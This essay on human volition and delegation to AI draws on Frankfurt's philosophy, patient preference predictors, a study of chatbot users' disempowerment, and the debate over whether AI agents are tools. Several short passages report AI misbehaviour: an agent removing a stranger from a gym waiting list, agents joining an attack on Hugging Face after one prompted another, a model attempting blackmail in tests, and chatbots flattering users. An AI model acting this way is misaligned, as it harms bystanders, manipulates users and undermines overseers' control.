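In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. He called it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to move her in this way. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

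Frankfurt also compares two addicts. One hates his craving and wants to act on his wish to stop, so when he takes the drug he feels overpowered. The other also takes the drug, but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls this second addict a wanton, and thinks he lacks something essential to being a person.

On Friday the woman wants to see her friends and also wants to stay on the sofa, and she would like the first desire to win. A chatbot can strengthen either desire, for instance by describing the food, and can give her reasons to back one of them, but she has to do the backing herself. She might try to hand over all her choices by resolving to do whatever the chatbot says, but she would still have one second-order volition, because she would want her wish to follow its advice to win. If she lost even that and just followed its answers, she would be closer to Frankfurt's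 wanton. Like Stiegler's consumers, she would have lost some volition without any machine necessarily gaining it.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew a different distinction, between deciding, which a computer can do, and choosing, which it can't. He saw deciding as calculation, such as finding the cheapest restaurant within a mile. Choosing takes judgement, which draws on a person's own experience and feelings. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this habit of reading too much understanding into a program the ELIZA effect, and think today's fluent models make it more of a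 risk.

Language models make it harder to distinguish deciding from setting the priorities behind a decision, because they can weigh a quieter room against a longer journey without anyone having written a formula. But it still matters whose priorities they use. If a woman looking for a restaurant says that quiet matters twice as much to her as distance, a program that ranks restaurants accordingly is only deciding. If she gives no priorities, the relative weights come from the model's training and its developer's rules.

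### Binding one's later will

People sometimes use a device to control what they will do later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. When he begs, they add more rope. In Frankfurt's terms, Ulysses knows he is about to have a desire he doesn't want to act on, and the rope serves his own purpose by stopping him from acting on it.

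The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a milder technique, the if-then plan, which ties an action to a cue and which he calls an implementation intention. "I want to exercise more" is a goal, whereas "if it is seven on Monday morning, I will put on my running shoes" is an if-then plan. Gollwitzer describes this as handing control of the action to the cue, because the person no longer has to decide when to start. In a 1997 experiment by Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report on their Christmas Eve within two days. About three-quarters of those who had chosen a time and place in advance did so, compared with about a third of the others. The person still sets the goal and writes the plan, and the cue only determines when she begins.

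The woman could use an AI agent in this way by telling it never to book a dinner over £300, even if she later asks it to. But Ulysses's crew couldn't hear him because they had wax in their ears, while an AI agent reads everything she types. If it follows her latest instruction, it will drop the limit as soon as she asks. If it keeps to the original one, she may be stuck with a limit that no longer suits her, as when the seventh friend joined. The payment card with a fixed limit is a better restraint because she can't persuade it to make an exception.

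### Predicting what a patient would want

The clearest proposals for predicting someone's will come from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stops at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and someone has to decide whether to keep giving her food and water artificially. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

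In many countries, a person who decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself should follow a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if she could, and a moral claim that others should act on that decision.

Several researchers have proposed using software to help with the factual question. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey many people about imagined illnesses and relate their answers to characteristics such as age, gender and religion. A program would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics was to want a treatment. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out critics' objection that such a prediction might have nothing to do with the patient's own values.

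Earp and colleagues responded with the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would take a language model and train it further on text by or about the patient. Depending on what she or her family allowed, this could include:

- her emails, blog posts, social media posts and health records
- answers she gave, while well, about treatments she might one day need
- her choices in games designed to make players trade one thing they value against another
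- what her relatives say about her preferences.

The developers could train the model on her medical answers many times and her shopping history only once, to give the medical answers more weight. The model would then estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences were. Earp and colleagues call her preferences about how the decision is made "second-order", in a different sense from Frankfurt's.

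### How well do relatives predict?

A P4 would be useful partly because relatives often guess wrong. Researchers usually test this by asking patients what they would want in an imagined emergency, and separately asking their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand made no significant difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median of 71% for the studies it covers, with a range of 33% to 100%.

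These percentages can be misleading when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered what to do after a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted 96% of the time whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right slightly more often.

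Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they agree perfectly. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so they would agree 95.1% of the time by chance (0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951). They actually agreed 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, which is poor. For a question about joining one type of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates' predictions were no better than chance.

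Nobody has yet fully tested the kind of model that Earp and colleagues proposed. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prototype using different machine-learning methods was up to 70.6% accurate. The prototype's developers, who included two earlier critics of the P4, said this matched or exceeded typical estimates for human surrogates. This is encouraging, but 70.6% is close to 68%, and the stroke study shows why such figures mean little unless the model and the relatives answer the same questions about the same patients.

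Predictions about real patients are also hard to check. Nobody can ask a patient what she wants while she is unconscious, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues would therefore test the model on people who can still answer, using imagined cases. Researchers already test relatives' predictions this way, but people may choose differently when an illness is real.

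### A correct prediction and a choice

Even if a P4 were nearly always right, its predictions would arguably not be the patient's choices. Some critics argue that respecting her requires acting on her reasons, which a program can't appreciate. Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard for software than for people. If S's husband remembered her saying clearly that she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors would take this seriously without first checking that he understood her reasons. A P4 could also cite evidence. In their example, a man wrote in an old email that he was sad the recipient's father could not communicate after a stroke, and that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that.

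Their reply is sound as a comparison between the program and relatives, but neither can supply S's own choice. If S could speak for herself, her doctors would ask her and follow her answer, even if a model that had been right 99% of the time had predicted the opposite. Her answer would have authority because she gave it, however easy it was to predict. While she is unconscious, she can't give one. A P4 could help with the factual part of substituted judgement, but other people would still have to decide whether to act on its estimate.

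In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using such predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Patients may care less about their families' involvement. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still prioritised it after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

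A predictor could also be useful while the patient can still choose. According to Earp and colleagues, the commentators Ballantyne and Style suggested that a P4 could draft instructions for her future care, which she could then correct and approve. The approved version is her own choice if she reads the draft and thinks it over, but if she signs it unread, the doctors will have little more than the model's guess.

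An AI agent might similarly predict that the woman will want to go out on Friday, then book a table without asking her. This would be a poor use of prediction even if the prediction were right, because she can say what she wants.

### Adopting a chatbot's answer

More often, people ask a chatbot what they should do and accept its answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic.

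The study calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published these approximate rates:

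| What the conversation might distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to it | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to it, in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

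Severe cases were rare, at 1 in 2,100 conversations, but that would be about 48,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations with a chatbot daily, as the study assumes for illustration. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The row on value judgements is the closest to volition. Users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and the chatbot gave a verdict, for instance that a partner was "toxic" and the user should leave. Users rarely pushed back. In the experiments described earlier, people were willing to pay to decide for themselves, but these users asked the chatbot to decide for them. They may have wanted relief from a painful question more than control.

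Some users also had the chatbot write their romantic messages and specify how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had sent the messages voluntarily, but they could not identify with what they had done, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements in this sample, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Their method usually depended on the user expressing regret in the same conversation, and someone who had completely adopted the chatbot's values would have no regret to express.

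In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but above average when a user had adopted false beliefs. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped people work out what they want.

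The study is also limited to one company's chatbot, and because it looks at separate conversations, it can't show how anyone changed over months. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has four levels, so the model could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were giving ratings.

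The definition is also hard to apply to someone who has no settled view. A person who is unsure whether she wants children may have no existing value for a chatbot to distort. Sharma and colleagues believe people have to discover their values for themselves, but asking for advice can be part of that. They accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself.

### When an answer stays

Guingrich and colleagues' concept of belief offloading may describe such a case better, because it concerns where a belief came from and how long it lasts. Under their definition, the chatbot's output must be part of the reason the person adopted the belief, she must reason from the belief or act on it, and the belief must keep guiding her in later situations.

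In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot for help wording a complaint to her partner. At that point, she has offloaded only the drafting. But the chatbot also remarks that the partner was inconsiderate, and she starts an argument because she now believes her partner doesn't respect her. If that belief goes on to shape her other decisions about the relationship, the case meets all three conditions. The belief could easily lead her to want to leave, though it is not itself a desire.

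Their paper offers no data on how often this happens. It also leaves open whether people can offload their moral commitments, or whether the idea even makes sense. Frankfurt's account suggests a partial answer. A commitment can originate in a chatbot's reply, but it becomes a person's own only if she endorses it, which she may do without much thought.

### Friends, advertising and custom

People have always taken their wants partly from others. Friends recommend restaurants, advertisers make people want things they had never heard of, and custom helps explain why people think of going out on a Friday rather than a Tuesday. If these influences don't take away a person's volition, it is not obvious why a chatbot's influence should.

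Frankfurt's theory supports this view, because it holds that a desire is her own if she backs it, wherever it came from. Critics reply that whoever shapes a desire may also shape whether she backs it. The objection is serious, but it also applies to parents and advertisers, so it can't show that chatbots are different.

Any difference must lie in how chatbots influence people. Guingrich and colleagues point to conversation and personalisation, which let a chatbot answer each person's doubts, whereas a book gives every reader the same words. They also note that millions of people use the same few models, so changing one could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. A friend with odd tastes affects only a small circle, whose other members may disagree with him. He also shares the consequences of his advice when, for example, he eats at the restaurant he recommended.

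But chatbots may reinforce people's existing wishes more than they create new ones. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree too readily with what the user already thought. Friends do this too, but unlike chatbots, they may tire of repeated messages about the same relationship.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed, and other studies in which AI assistance made people's work more alike. They don't report a comparison with the influence of a friend.

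A fair comparison would randomly assign people with an open question, such as whether to change careers, to discuss it with a chatbot, a friend or nobody. Researchers would record each person's priorities beforehand and interview them again months later. If the chatbot group had moved further from their earlier priorities, become more alike, or were less able to explain their new plans in their own terms than the other groups, that would be evidence of a difference. Researchers could also tell the chatbot group that another model had recommended the opposite, and see whether they still wanted what they had chosen.

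If the chatbot and friend groups had similar results, chatbots would look like one more source of advice, at least for the people and questions in the study. That wouldn't rule out an effect across a whole population. Researchers could look for one by tracking what users of a popular model say they want before and after an update, and comparing any change with that among users of a model that wasn't updated.

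## Whether AI agents are tools or something new

People disagree about whether AI agents are just another tool, much as they disagree about whether chatbots change people's priorities more than friends do. Often one side is describing the system, for instance whether it has goals of its own, while the other is describing what people delegate to it. A claim about the system can't refute a claim about what people delegate, so both sides may be right.

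### Harari's knife

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is probably the best-known advocate of the view that AI is a break with the past. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent that can learn, change and make decisions by itself. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that a person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, whereas AI is a knife that can decide for itself.

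Harari describes what the system is, but his examples differ in strength. A knife that chose between salad and murder would be choosing its own goal, which takes volition. Harari also writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, that Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible but not write new commentaries on it, whereas AI can write them. A program that writes a commentary on request needs only agency in the thin sense, since it chooses the words and the argument but not the task.

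The evidence on AI agents supports the commentary example much better than the knife example. Even the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list was acting on what its user seemed to want. But nobody had told it to remove anyone, and an agent can hurt people as much by choosing bad means as by pursuing a bad end.

Harari's contrast also leaves out the devices in between. A landmine kills whoever steps on it without anyone deciding to kill that person, yet few people would call it an agent. AI agents are new because nobody worked out their choices beforehand. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, in *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within rigid boundaries. Their argument would count against agency in the thick sense, but not in the thin one.

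### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also sees AI agents as something new, although he has a much lower opinion of them. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that people have made it possible to act successfully without understanding anything. A sea wave can affect things but can't learn to do so more effectively, whereas Floridi thinks systems such as ChatGPT can, without being intelligent. He thinks no earlier culture had met anything like them, except in animals or in the gods and spirits people believed in.

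"Never before" is too strong, since the draughts program that Wiener discussed in 1960 had already learned to beat its author. Floridi's evidence that the models understand nothing is also out of date. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and got an answer he considered idiotic, but current models solve such riddles easily. If he replied that a system could solve every riddle and still understand nothing, it would be hard to say what would count as evidence against him. He makes a more useful suggestion in a later lecture, which Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* summarises. He would ask what kind of agents these systems are and how we should respond to their presence, instead of debating whether AI really thinks.

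van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that a chatbot produces a meaningful text only together with a user, who words the prompt and judges the result. The user and the chatbot act as a pair, and the user is intelligent. She was writing in 2023 about chatbots that stopped after each reply. Programmers who use today's coding agents contribute less to each action but still make most of the planning decisions, so her objection fits them well. It fits Andrew's gym booking much less well, because he learned of the cancellation only afterwards.

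van Lier also thinks that Floridi's idea of an agent is too broad, because in a 2004 paper he and Jeff Sanders counted anything that changes its surroundings, including an earthquake. She would keep the word for things that have some control over what they do. One of her examples is the "self-driving laboratory", in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. One could call it autonomous, because it does what only a researcher could do before, or highly automated, because its training and equipment limit what it can try. She leaves the question open. It matters less if one asks what the researchers have handed over, which is the choice of experiments and the work of running them, but not the choice of what the laboratory is for.

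In *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, Carrigan (2023) replies to Floridi that ChatGPT doesn't improve in a self-directed way, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. He is right about how the models learn. But just as a college that trains secretaries doesn't write their letters, a firm that directs a model's training doesn't choose each user's restaurant.

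Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency emerges from social interactions rather than being a property of a system, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also point out that if the public believes AI models are agents, blame can shift from companies to software, which gives companies a reason to encourage the belief. Air Canada tried to shift blame in a similar way when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice. The setting may well affect whether people call the software an agent, but it doesn't change whether the software or the user picked the restaurant.

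### A library that can act

On the other side, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) say in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to view large AI models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense and reorganise information. The price of wheat, for example, sums up what thousands of farmers and buyers know, and a baker can use it without knowing anything about the harvest.

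A language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing in a similar way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, more bluntly calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

A library catalogue can help someone find a restaurant guide, but it can't book a table as an AI agent can. Two of the four researchers, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, addressed this difference in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay for *The Economist* in October 2026. They now describe agents as animated storybooks, which tell a story and also act it out in the world. They draw on Albert Lord's study of illiterate Yugoslav singers, who did not memorise their long epics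 but recombined stock heroes, fights and phrases at each performance. A model can recombine mathematics and computer code in the same way as stories, and the program that runs it turns the model's instructions into actions.

Shalizi and Farrell use this idea to explain how agents go wrong. In the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, mentioned earlier, one agent apparently paused when it realised what it was taking part in, then rejoined after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell think the message moved it onto a different storyline. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because one can find a story afterwards to fit almost anything an agent does.

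The essay concedes that these systems act, which the comparison with a catalogue had left out. Farrell and Shalizi still reject the narrower claim that large models are "self-motivated agents in the making", which they called a category error in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute five months earlier. They can reject volition and accept thin agency, because a system without motives of its own can still choose a restaurant for someone. A model can also have thin agency even though its knowledge came from other people, since most of a human assistant's knowledge did too.

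Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, also concedes that agents can now write code and keep rewriting it until it works. But he maintains that they can't be accountable, however useful they become. Critics had compared language models to parrots that repeat likely patterns of words, and he describes agents as a flock of such parrots working on one another's output.

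### How normal a technology?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for continuity, but they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Farrell and colleagues say that writing and markets had markedly different effects from steam or electricity, so people who see AI as continuous with the past disagree about which earlier developments it resembles.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. An invention changes society only when people adopt it, and adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work around it. For example, factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling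 AI as it does more.

This argument is largely about what people will hand over and how quickly, so Harari can't answer it by saying that AI is an agent. A better reply is that people may hand over control before anyone has reorganised the work. The employee with 300 agent actions to approve already has the job of controlling AI, but she has very little real authority. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that firms will learn from expensive mistakes, as factory owners did. That answer works best when the firm that makes the mistake also bears the loss, but the gym's customer and the volunteer at Matplotlib were harmed by strangers' agents.

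Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. In an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, they agreed that AI able to do practically everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. So their claim is about AI as it is and as they expect it to develop, and it could stop being true.

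### Judgement and past alarms

People who see nothing new in AI often point out that earlier fears about technology, beginning with Plato's about writing, mostly didn't come true. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that writing, print and calculators didn't cause the collapse people feared, but argue that AI differs from them in three ways.

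Their first difference is scope. People handed memory to writing and arithmetic to the calculator but kept the judging, whereas they can hand judgement itself to AI. This is the most convincing of the three claims, but de Prony's clerks and Braverman's machinists had already lost their judgement to other people, so all that is new is handing it to software. Most users also hand over less of their judgement than AI can take on, as the programmers' planning decisions show.

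The second difference is incentive. Companies mostly build AI systems to maximise engagement, according to Margondai and colleagues, whereas nobody designed a calculator to keep people using it for as long as possible. Commercial television companies had the same incentive long before AI. The incentive may apply less to an agent that books a table in two minutes than to a chatbot someone talks to all evening, although the agent's supplier would still like people to use it for more errands.

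Finally, they argue that an AI system that remembers its users gets better at predicting them while they practise less, whereas a book never adapted to its reader. But online shops and search engines adapted to their users years before chatbots, and good secretaries adapted to their employers before computers, so this distinguishes AI from writing and calculators but not from everything that came before.

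Their evidence that people lose skills doesn't clearly support a break from earlier tools either. They cite a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI for several months found fewer precancerous growths during colonoscopies done without it, and another in which people who relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory. They call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive". Both studies concern fairly narrow skills, and satellite navigation is an older technology. If anything, the studies suggest that AI affects people in much the same way as earlier devices, and that those devices were more harmful than we tend to assume.

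The record of past alarms is also less reassuring than it looks. The alarm about calculators seems to have been excessive, but nobody has properly tested Plato's alarm about writing. Although Farrell and colleagues see AI as continuous with earlier technologies, they call past worries about print and television reasonable. They add that editors, peer review, libel law and deposit insurance reduced the harm from earlier inventions, and that these safeguards came from "concerted and sustained efforts". An alarm can look excessive afterwards because people acted on it. The record is therefore a poor reason to do nothing, even though it gives good reason to doubt predictions of collapse.

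### Acting and speaking among others

The philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of active life suggests another way to tell AI agents from earlier aids, based on what the person stops doing. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she divides active life into labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking and cleaning, meets recurring needs. Work makes lasting things, such as a table. Action means beginning something new among other people, usually by speaking to them, and so showing them who one is.

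Arendt says that people can live without labouring, because they can force others to labour for them. Such a life may be unjust, but it is still human, whereas a life without speech and action is not, because it is no longer lived among other people. On this view, handing muscular work to an engine or sums to a calculator never threatened anything essential, but handing over one's dealings with other people would.

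Most of what people delegate to AI agents falls well short of what worried Arendt. Booking a table is a chore, and the woman still has to go to the dinner and talk to her friends. The closest cases are those of users who regretted letting a chatbot write their romantic messages. The same could happen if someone let an agent settle a quarrel with her brother or speak for her at a residents' meeting.

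One reply is that people have always let others speak for them. Lawyers argue for clients, and politicians read speeches that someone else wrote. But a lawyer is also a person involved in the dispute, who can be moved by the other side and advise the client to settle. If two neighbours' AI agents negotiate over a fence, the neighbours may get a sensible agreement without speaking to each other. That could be an improvement for neighbours who only shout, but it would be a loss if most people dealt with most of their neighbours this way.

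Another reply is that software could take over the chores and leave more time for action. Arendt feared that automation would free people from labour when they had forgotten the higher activities that made this freedom worth having. New chores may also fill the time, as they did for Cowan's housewives.

In Arendt's argument, a person who relies on software instead of speaking for herself has lost the same thing whether the software is an agent, a storybook or an elaborate catalogue.

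### Where the two sides agree

Much of the dispute disappears when the claims are made specific. Farrell and Shalizi can be right that an AI agent recombines human culture and has no motives of its own, and Margondai and colleagues can also be right that people now leave judgements to it that they never left to a calculator. DeMott can also call an agent its user's instrument in law even if the agent chose the restaurant.

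People still disagree about whether the software ever sets its own goals. In tests, one of Anthropic's models tried to blackmail people to get its way. Harari's knife would fairly describe a system that had come to want something for itself. Shalizi and Farrell instead see the blackmail as a role the model had slipped into, citing Anthropic's conclusion that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. That origin doesn't quite settle the question, because people also get some of their desires from stories. An agent that kept returning to one aim, whatever role its instructions gave it, would be better evidence for Harari, though someone being blackmailed would have the same reason to worry either way.

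### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever seeks power. Runciman had already described states and companies as artificial agents. Kulveit and colleagues ask why these agents have served people as well as they have. They think it is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and companies could not run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, a company needs staff and customers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on.

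If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and one that refuses may lose out to its rivals. People then have less bargaining power because employers depend less on their labour. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms has less need to keep workers content, and those firms can use their wealth to influence its laws. As people lose influence over the economy, they therefore find it harder to keep influence over the state, and the loss could become practically irreversible.

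This argument depends on what people hand over and how much of it they hand over collectively. A woman who lets an agent book her dinner can book the next one herself, and a firm that replaces a bookkeeper can hire another. The danger comes when millions of such decisions, each sensible, add up to a change that nobody can reverse. That danger would be the same whether or not the software was intelligent, and whether it was closer to a market or to a mind.

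One objection is that institutions in many countries already provide schooling, pensions and care to people they don't need, such as children, pensioners and people too ill to work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these groups have relatives who work and vote, and that most workers expect to grow old themselves. No society has yet had to look after a population in which hardly anyone was needed.

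States funded largely by oil are the closest comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are undemocratic, which fits the argument. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Its example suggests that people can keep their influence if they secure it while they are still needed. But Norway is a limited test, because it still needs Norwegians as teachers, nurses and soldiers.
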